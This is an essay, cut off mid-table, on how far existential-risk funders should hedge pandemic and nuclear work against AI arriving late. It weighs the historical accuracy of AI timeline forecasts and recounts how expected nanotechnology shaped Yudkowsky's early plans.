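# Hedging existential-risk portfolios against long or mistaken AI timelines

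## Why AI timelines bear on work against other risks

An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed most people alive would qualify only if the survivors never recovered. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but warned that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. He expected most of the danger to come from human technology. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence.

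Many of the funders and researchers who try to prevent existential catastrophes now give AI most of their effort, partly because they expect it to transform the world within years. The rest goes to existential risks not mainly caused by AI, especially engineered pandemics (outbreaks of designed or altered pathogens) and nuclear war. How much effort should stay on these other risks depends a good deal on when AI transforms the world, if it does.

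Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the phrase for AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*). Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. The philosopher Toby Ord uses more concrete markers in *Broad timelines* (2026): AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Ord conceded to a reader that these could arrive years apart. He chose them because many plans need to produce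 results before that point, since upheaval will probably disrupt whatever matures later.

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. Somebody who answers "2032" often means a median, with half the probability on later dates. The spread can be wide; Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Late or never worlds are futures in which transformative AI is at least 15 years away or never comes. A portfolio is the whole set of projects that a funder or a community supports, as opposed to one person's choice.

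### The exposure window

Short timelines make AI work more urgent, and they also make nearly everything else less important. The reason is the exposure window: the years during which another risk can strike before transformative AI changes the situation. Let *r* be the probability of the event in any one year and *T* the number of years until transformative AI. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^*T*. So the chance that the event happens at least once in the window is

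1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

At a 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear conflict, the chance of a conflict before transformative AI arrives is 22% if AI is 50 years away, 7% if it is 15 years away, and about 2.5% if it is 5 years away. Shorter timelines therefore leave much less nuclear risk to prevent before AI arrives, even though the yearly risk is the same.

The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that *r* is constant, and *T* is the date at which AI would arrive if no war intervened. It also counts wars, most of which would not be existential catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at roughly 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's). The risk from nuclear war is far smaller when only existential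 catastrophes are counted, but shortening the window from 50 years to 15 still removes about two-thirds of it, or slightly more.

Slow projects lose more than this. A programme that takes ten years to get going and then halves the yearly risk of conflict from 0.5% to 0.25% would lower the total chance of conflict over 50 years by about 8 percentage points. Over 15 years, it would work for only five and lower the chance by just over 1 point. Shortening the window by a factor of a little over three therefore cuts the programme's value by a factor of seven.

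This formula fits nuclear war better than engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate with every year in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which spike around one event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field). War and asteroids are state risks, but the paper classifies synthetic biology as a step risk because the danger arrives with the technology. If transformative AI comes first, the period in which an extinction-level plague is possible might never begin, which makes the case against biosecurity on short timelines stronger than the formula suggests.

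AI could bring the risk of a biological catastrophe forward. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) claims that nobody today can build a pathogen that kills everyone, because the science does not exist. If AI packed a century of research into a decade, somebody could perhaps do it by 2036, even if every AI model refused to help. The annual risk *r* would then rise as the timeline *T* shortened. To illustrate the arithmetic, twelve years at 2% a year carry almost the same total risk as fifty years at 0.5%. A reader fairly objected in a comment that the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not our ability to manage it. Whether *r* rises or falls depends on which of the two gains more, so the nuclear figures can't be applied directly to pandemics.

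### Whether transformative AI ends the old risks

This reasoning treats the arrival of transformative AI as a cut-off, which makes sense only if it ends the old risks or changes them radically. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explicitly assumes that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what humanity wants, would pose no existential risk itself and would be powerful enough to remove the others.

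Muehlhauser's comparison with the Industrial Revolution gives this some support, since few plans would survive a change on that scale. But it also gives the best reason for doubt, because many countries, religions and political systems lasted for decades or centuries after the Industrial Revolution. People who had pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before it did good that outlasted it, and they could probably have predicted that. Work now on improving how governments make decisions, or on lowering the risk of war, might have similarly lasting benefits. The cut-off assumption may be more likely than not to hold, but it is well short of certain, and the formula leaves out any benefits that would last beyond the cut-off.

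Some people think AI undercuts work on other risks because they expect aligned AI to solve the remaining problems better than people can now. The main reply is that problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Excellent treatments for HIV exist, for example, but political decisions in the United States have taken away much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. Constraints on energy and hardware, laws, and public opposition can all delay a solution that an AI system has already found. Another objection is that an AI that solves everything might also solve AI safety, yet few people see that as a reason to stop working on AI safety.

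The pessimistic version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone and so make other efforts moot. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that outcome is. A worldwide nuclear war would also make most other efforts moot, yet hardly anyone proposes dropping everything else until that danger has passed. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, other work still matters in the remaining 90% of futures. Someone who puts the chance at 90% would be right to conclude that other work matters in few futures.

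Another argument is that funders should save their money and start again once things settle, because AI will upset so much that current plans will be obsolete. But a field loses expertise while its funders wait, and if the upheaval is too unpredictable for pandemic planning, it should be too unpredictable for most AI work as well. Forecasts of total upheaval have also failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable: human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, none of which happened.

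These replies show that work on other risks keeps some of its value, but they don't address the simpler argument for concentrating on AI, which is that AI matters more. Even if pandemic work might keep 30% of its value in a world with transformative AI, or all of it, a funder could still do more good by moving the money to AI. Anyone defending a share for other risks has to show that the money does at least as much good there as it would in AI.

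### The argument for diversifying

A hedge is spending that pays off mainly if the forecast behind the rest of the portfolio is wrong. The argument for one runs as follows:

1. Confident dates for transformative AI may be wrong.
2. If AI comes late or never, other existential risks matter more than a short timeline implies.
3. Some of the capacity to deal with those risks cannot be rebuilt quickly once it has gone.

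So a community that expects AI soon should keep some of that capacity alive anyway.

Hardly anyone denies that forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive may be wrong, but people disagree about how much probability to give to its arriving late or never. Bostrom points out that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may be much larger than that probability. He was writing about estimates of catastrophe, but the same applies to a forecaster who gives late arrival a 2% chance. The most prominent comment under Ord's essay argues that most people should focus on short timelines, yet it accepts that the distribution should be wide. The commenter gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. That threshold differs from transformative AI and might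 come earlier, and half the probability still lies beyond five years.

The exposure-window argument implies that other risks matter more if transformative AI arrives late. If short timelines lower the value of nuclear work because they leave fewer years of exposure, long timelines must raise it. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, with AI raising the risk of engineered pandemics and great powers more likely to fight, so a long wait would accumulate more risk than the historical rate suggests. The exposure-window argument assumes that transformative AI ends the exposure. If nuclear danger persists afterwards, the value of nuclear work depends less on when AI arrives, and the case for funding it rests less on hedging.

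The main disagreement is over whether work on other risks can be rebuilt later if it is neglected now. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that it is easier to move from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to work out a new strategy. If the same is true of pandemic and nuclear work, funders could put everything into AI now and return to the other risks if AI fails to arrive. Delaney makes an exception for work that needs serial time, such as community building, where steps must happen in sequence and more money later cannot speed them up. Defenders of diversification need much of biosecurity and nuclear policy to fall under that exception. They can also argue that while a funder waits, the ordinary yearly risk continues with fewer people working to reduce it.

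Supporters of concentration have one more objection, which is that short timelines offer more leverage. The same commenter holds that a given effort does more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people have prepared for that case, the world will still look much as it does today, and there is more risk to reduce. Forethought disputes how general this advantage is. But if it holds even roughly, a funder could accept all three premises and still keep only a small hedge, because the premises don't establish how large the hedge should be.

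### What people mean by hedging

Ord uses "hedging" mostly to mean insuring against AI arriving early. He wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that professionals already working on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

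Insurance against AI arriving late, the kind relevant to pandemic and nuclear work, shifts resources in the opposite direction from insurance against AI arriving early. Ord's examples of slow projects worth keeping, such as founding a research field or training students, mostly concern AI, but his reasoning extends to other risks. Some investors also practise mission hedging, which means buying assets that rise with AI progress so that they have more to give if AI advances quickly. A government that has ignored AI lacks insurance against early arrival, while a foundation that has put nearly everything into AI lacks insurance against late arrival. Telling either to "hedge more" is bad advice unless it specifies which outcome to hedge against.

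### Why a large funder's problem differs from an individual's

A large funder's hundredth grant in AI safety will usually achieve less than its first, and a small field can close altogether if such a funder leaves. Coefficient Giving has cited "rapidly diminishing returns" as a reason not to commit to one outlook, and it puts significant money behind each outlook it finds highly plausible.

One researcher has no such effect and cannot usefully split a career across risks by percentage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends that someone acting alone do whatever has the most impact at the margin; comparative advantage starts to matter when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions. A virologist can therefore move to AI safety and consistently hope that the community keeps other virologists where they are, because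 the community's portfolio can be broad even if each person specialises.

People with the same AI timelines can also reasonably plan for different years, depending on whether they contribute money or labour. For work on preventing an AI takeover, Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes soon. Funders probably have more leverage if timelines are somewhat longer, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums.

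A big funder has a further difficulty because the same organisation chooses both its main bet and its hedge. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that in grantmaking generally, several able people thinking independently in separate organisations are more likely to hedge well than the same people on one team. If everyone who decides the pandemic budget also expects transformative AI within five years, that budget is exposed to the mistake it is supposed to insure against.

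## What the record of AI forecasts shows

The argument for a hedge starts from the premise that confident dates for transformative AI may be wrong. The history often used to defend that premise is more complicated than its defenders suggest, and one well-known finding about it came from a spreadsheet error. In their account, AI researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and the machines have never arrived on time. If the record were that simple, a funder could discount today's short timelines and leave more money with pandemic and nuclear work.

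Most of the old forecasts concern human-level AI, a machine that can think roughly as well as a person in all areas. Transformative AI is a different threshold, because it could arrive while machines are still worse than people at many things.

### The 95 collected predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. The experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years after they were made, a range that included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished the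 experts from the non-experts or from the people who had already been wrong, and that everyone should be far less certain about dates.

Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect AI forecasts to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks, get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Somebody who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades, and the event can happen only once. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", the steady work whose duration people estimate fairly well, from insight, whose timing hardly anyone can predict. Many forecasters had extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain without showing that grind alone would be enough to produce human-level AI.

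The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from other people. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about method, which marked predictions that rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison.

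Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by type of forecaster. Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of cases and more than 75 years ahead in 8%. The shares were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are tiny, but they do seem to differ. The data don't show which group was right. AGI researchers may know more, or optimists may be more likely to become AGI researchers.

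AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the same collection. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, removed duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted AI about equally far in the future. However, all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This suggests that the pioneers were too optimistic, but the evidence is only six public statements.

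### How over-hyped early AI was

Public statements are a poor guide to what a whole field believed, because people with exciting views have more reason to publish them. AI Impacts compared the collected statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of the 63 who gave a date for human-level AI, about 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% chose between twenty and fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) points out that the median answer was fifty years, whereas most later surveys had medians of thirty to forty. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who meant 35 years may have rounded up to fifty.

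When Grace wrote, almost three-quarters of the answers could still have proved right. The fifty-year deadline passed in 2022, so a majority of the 63 respondents named dates that were too early. But that is a much milder failure than the usual story suggests, and the evidence comes from ten times as many people as the six early statements.

Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Coefficient Giving in 2016, tracing famous predictions back to their sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, when some researchers did predict rapid progress. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines and transforming science by 1978. By 1970, he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

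The two most quoted examples are weaker evidence. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he was discussing which jobs people would keep, and he expected those to include some manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague who had spent time with the journalist complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary.

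Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed them. The 1980s boom was mostly in expert systems, commercial programs that encoded specialists' rules for one narrow task. The collection of predictions contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In the first fifteen years or so, some AI researchers predicted that human-level machines would arrive soon, but most of them then stopped, so it isn't true that researchers have been predicting this continually for seventy years. About 70% of the collection comes from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions about AI forecasts.

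The field also had good critics at the time. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods then in use, and Muehlhauser judges him to have been largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with optimists, he might have believed the hype. More than 40 hours, of the sort an analyst at a large funder might spend, would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view. He admits that he can't remove hindsight from this exercise. Still, it implies that a funder can do better by looking for critics like Dreyfus today and checking whether their objections hold up than by applying a standard discount to every AI forecast.

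### Scoring the 2016 survey

Shorter-range AI forecasts can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, which nobody can score until it arrives. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and 352 of the 1,634 approached replied, according to Slate Star Codex. Their median estimate for human-level AI was 2056. They also estimated when AI would manage 32 narrow tasks, such as writing good Python code or folding laundry, by giving the number of years until each task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible.

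Levermore (2023) checked the median forecasts six and a half years later using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

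The researchers scored 0.21. By Levermore's count AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, and the forecasts implied about nine. Levermore also tested whether a general shift would have helped:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |
| Every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
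| Every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

So the forecasts had no overall bias worth correcting, but they were wrong in particular fields. AI moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The researchers had given AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and it took less than seven. They had given it the same chance of winning at the video game Angry Birds within four years, but it still hadn't done so by February 2023. A forecaster could therefore be right about software and still be years off about AI that transforms the physical economy.

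The score of 0.21 is respectable but not outstanding. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. But a person who gave every milestone a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which was a little harsh on the researchers, and some verdicts were subjective. Levermore cautions that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

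In the same survey, AI Impacts asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways and got inconsistent answers. The median answer was 40 years when the question asked how long until it had a 50% chance of arriving, but the median probability of it arriving within 40 years was 30%. A funder who relies on a survey median is therefore relying partly on how the question was phrased.

### Recent errors in both directions

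Since 2022, forecasters have more often been too slow than too fast about what AI can do. In that year a tournament on existential risk brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

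| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median forecast had machines capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million, so the experts weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

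Three years later, experts were still forecasting progress that was too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. A note below the post makes the jump look smaller by explaining that the test had only 15 problems, that earlier models had between them already solved three, and that GPT-5.2 added just two that no model had solved before.

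*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) is the newest grading of AI forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. His own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd calls their error small and says that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The error is small for forecasts of about a year, but a threefold stretch would turn a five-year timeline into fifteen years.

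Forecasters who paid close attention to benchmarks did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some of those whose cybersecurity forecasts were wrong had judged the test hard and had not extended the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports similar results on benchmarks. It also reports that forecasters had expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and too much public attention to AI.

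In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. The group first estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to closer to 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. So even this scenario, which many readers thought wildly fast, overestimated the pace of progress by less than a factor of two in its early period.

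On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI was advancing faster than most of the forecasts Todd graded had predicted for that period. This can happen because the question requires a single system to pass every test on a fixed list, so one neglected test can delay the date while scores on other tests rise sharply. Weakly general AI is still a lower threshold than transformative AI.

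The results of large surveys have also swung. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24 between the two surveys, which suggests that neither figure was precise.

### From past failures to present forecasts

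Every dated prediction of human-level AI that has failed so far was too early, because nobody can show that a date was too late until the AI exists. A list of these failed predictions will therefore look like proof of over-optimism, regardless of how good the forecasters were. Forecasts that were too late are easy to find in areas where AI has already succeeded, such as Olympiad mathematics.

A similar flaw affects Armstrong and Sotala's argument that current predictions resemble the failed ones and so probably share their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year groups would have failed, but only two twenty-year groups and one thirty-year group.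 Ten-year predictions would be half of the failures but a third of all predictions. If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should be shorter than the rest, so a close match between them is no evidence that today's forecasters repeat old mistakes.

AI Impacts counts the similarity of forecasts made before and after 2000 as a mild mark against them, because people who were learning from events should have changed their answers. But a sensible forecaster can also say for decades that AI is twenty years off, as in the old joke. Someone who gives human-level AI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year has a median forecast about 23 years away, and if it doesn't arrive this year, the median will still be 23 years away next year.

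Bold forecasts get more publicity and are easier to remember. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026, four of the five predictions it had settled were wrong, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is useful evidence about loud predictions, but five hand-picked cases can't show how forecasters do in general. People who work on existential risk also made memorably wrong forecasts of when advanced nanotechnology would arrive, and those call for the same caution.

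Selection does justify some correction to particular sources. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that forecasts in voluntary public statements are less than a decade earlier than those in surveys, and that forecasts from groups selected for optimism are around two decades earlier. This matters for anyone who gets their timelines mainly from people who have chosen to work on AGI. But the estimate dates from 2015, and the forecasters who since then seem to have underestimated the pace of progress include many from outside those groups.

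Vague targets make it harder to tell whether past forecasts were right or wrong. In one series of interviews, one researcher took human-level AI to mean a system that processes information on the same principles as people, while another took it to mean machines that could do about 80% of human jobs. These could arrive years apart, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" may come true under only one of the definitions. A funder of pandemic work needs to know whether the forecast event would end the exposure window.

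Supporters of short timelines can fairly add that today's evidence is much better, which in their view makes the 1960s the wrong comparison. Good had no working system to measure and was guessing. A forecaster now has years of benchmark results and can check predictions every few months, the kind of feedback Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Progress has also looked more like grind, with larger investments producing fairly steady gains. Someone who dismissed forecasts of fast progress in 2022 because of AI's history of hype would have done badly over the next four years, at least on benchmarks.

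That answers the claim that short timelines are just the old hype again. It gives less support to any particular date, because forecasts of the last step, from high benchmark scores to a transformed civilisation, still have no track record. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views about long-term risks, so people who were right about benchmarks did not share a distinctive view of the longer term. Expert panels that underestimated benchmark progress, such as the one with a median of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, may still be right that deployment is slow, so their errors about test scores are not enough reason to make their AGI dates earlier by a similar amount.

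### A correction a funder can justify

A poor forecasting record is a reason to put less trust in a predicted date, which could be too early or too late. Suppose a funder's median for transformative AI is five years away. The table keeps that median and widens the 80% range, assuming that an error by a given factor is equally likely in either direction (a lognormal distribution).

| 80% range | Chance of arrival within 2 years | Chance of arrival after more than 15 years |
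|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 10 years | 5% | 2% |
| 1.7 to 15 years | 14% | 10% |
| 1 to 25 years | 23% | 19% |

Moving from the first row to the second makes a late arrival of AI about five times as likely, which helps the case for pandemic and nuclear work. It also nearly triples the chance that AI arrives within two years, which strengthens the case for urgent work on AI. A funder who cites the record of failed forecasts to justify a hedge against late arrival also has to accept the higher chance of early arrival.

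The record makes the first row hard to defend, though it doesn't show which row is right. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 within about its first year, and company leaders have been off by a factor of up to three. The wait expected by respondents to the large researcher survey fell by more than a third in one year. Forecasts of the full time to transformative AI could easily be off by more. A funder whose median is five years should probably assign at least a 10% chance to transformative AI taking more than fifteen, before considering any specific reasons to expect a delay or a halt.

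Any change to a forecast's median should have a reason tied to the forecast's source. Dates from company leaders should be moved somewhat later, because those leaders have recently expected progress too soon, while superforecasters' predictions of benchmark scores should be moved somewhat earlier. The record offers no good support for delaying every forecast by ten or twenty years because "AI is always overhyped", and doing so would have made the forecasts of the past four years worse. The same distribution also shouldn't be widened twice. Ord's range is already very wide, so the failures of the 1960s are no reason to widen it further.

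## How expected nanotechnology shaped early priorities

Around 2000, some of the people who later made AI risk a field of study worried at least as much about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds products molecule by molecule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on AI risk, expected it by about 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. He planned a research institute partly to get superintelligent AI built first. Nanotechnology of this kind still doesn't exist, so the episode is a rare example of people concerned with existential risk planning around a technological deadline that turned out to be wrong.

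### Assemblers and grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny mobile machines, called assemblers, that would build complex objects by bonding atoms, a few at a time, into almost any stable pattern. If such machines could also copy themselves, they might multiply out of control and consume the Earth's resources, a scenario known as grey goo.

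Self-replicating machines are frightening because their growth compounds. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a more technical book, Drexler proposed production systems that could double themselves in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become about a trillion tonnes after fifty doublings, in less than six days. However, Drexler was describing factories that somebody supplies with materials and power. A replicator in the wild would have to find both itself, and nobody has shown that it could grow nearly that fast.

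*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a list of sudden disasters that could cause extinction. Nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered pathogen followed, in that order. Bostrom ordered the list roughly by probability but meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Accidental grey goo came only sixth, because careful engineers could prevent it, for example by making the nanomachines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature.

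Bostrom worried more about malice and war. Someone could release bacteria-sized replicators to eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. He thought these would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so he expected a period of vulnerability. Governments would also struggle to control the technology because it needs no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous plants. Even if defences came first, rival states might enter an arms race in which each had a strong reason to strike first. He thought having superintelligence early would help because it could shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

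This argument gives a reason to prefer one order of arrival. It becomes a reason to hurry only if nanotechnology is close.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. In it, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and considered deliberate misuse virtually certain. He relied mostly on laboratory news that machines could produce any DNA sequence and that microscope probes could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving.

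In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) based a strategy on the forecast. His goal was the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of intelligence greater than a human's. He wanted to reach it through a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He estimated when each competing technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. His estimates were nanotechnology by 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading (running a human mind on a computer) in 2040. AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. He considered uploading too far behind to catch up. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, but in the plan itself he preferred 2005.

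The hurry came from the expectation of nanotechnology. In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote that from an altruistic point of view he didn't care whether the Singularity came immediately or in ten thousand years, except that a longer wait gave humanity more time to destroy itself. In the plan, he added that people couldn't risk being picky about the kind of Singularity they got.

The case for building AI quickly depended almost entirely on how soon nanotechnology would arrive and how deadly it would be. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 70% chance of killing everyone before a slow, careful AI project could finish, and that the careful project would be safe. A rushed AI that arrived in time would be the better choice even with a 50% chance of catastrophe, because a 50% chance of survival is better than 30%. But if the risk from nanotechnology is only 2%, the rushed project has to be at least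 98% safe to do as well as the careful one.

Yudkowsky left very little room for error in predicting when nanotechnology would arrive. Before he moved his median to 2010, he put it at 2012 and gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at the current rate of progress. That left only 5% for all other outcomes, including arrival after 2020 or never. He reached these figures by interpolating between experts' guesses and adjusting for recent news. He also admitted that he couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take. Without one, it is hard to see how he could justify 95% confidence in an 18-year window.

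He did prepare for one possible error, that nanotechnology might arrive before AI. He suggested designing survival stations in space in advance, designing a seed AI that could run on the powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible, and preserving knowledge of AI where it might survive a nuclear war. He treated late nanotechnology only as good news, writing that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020. But if nanotechnology was late, hurrying AI meant accepting extra danger for no benefit. A funder who expects AI soon can make a similar mistake by preparing carefully for AI to come even earlier while giving little thought to the plan's downsides if AI came late.

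Under the plan, a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute would employ the first programmers and eventually fund the final AI project. Yudkowsky thought it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The institute began in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Early on, it estimated that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. By then Yudkowsky had given up much of the original plan, including open-source development, because he believed a small private team might be enough.

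As Garfinkel understands it, the nanotechnology forecast was a substantial part of the justification for founding the institute, and Yudkowsky's plan supports that reading. But the forecast explains Yudkowsky's haste better than his interest in AI, since he also wanted the Singularity for its own sake and intended to spend his life on it. He might well have started something similar without the forecast.

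### What conference-goers feared in 2008

The worry outlasted Yudkowsky's early plans, and it wasn't only his. For their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford that July for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
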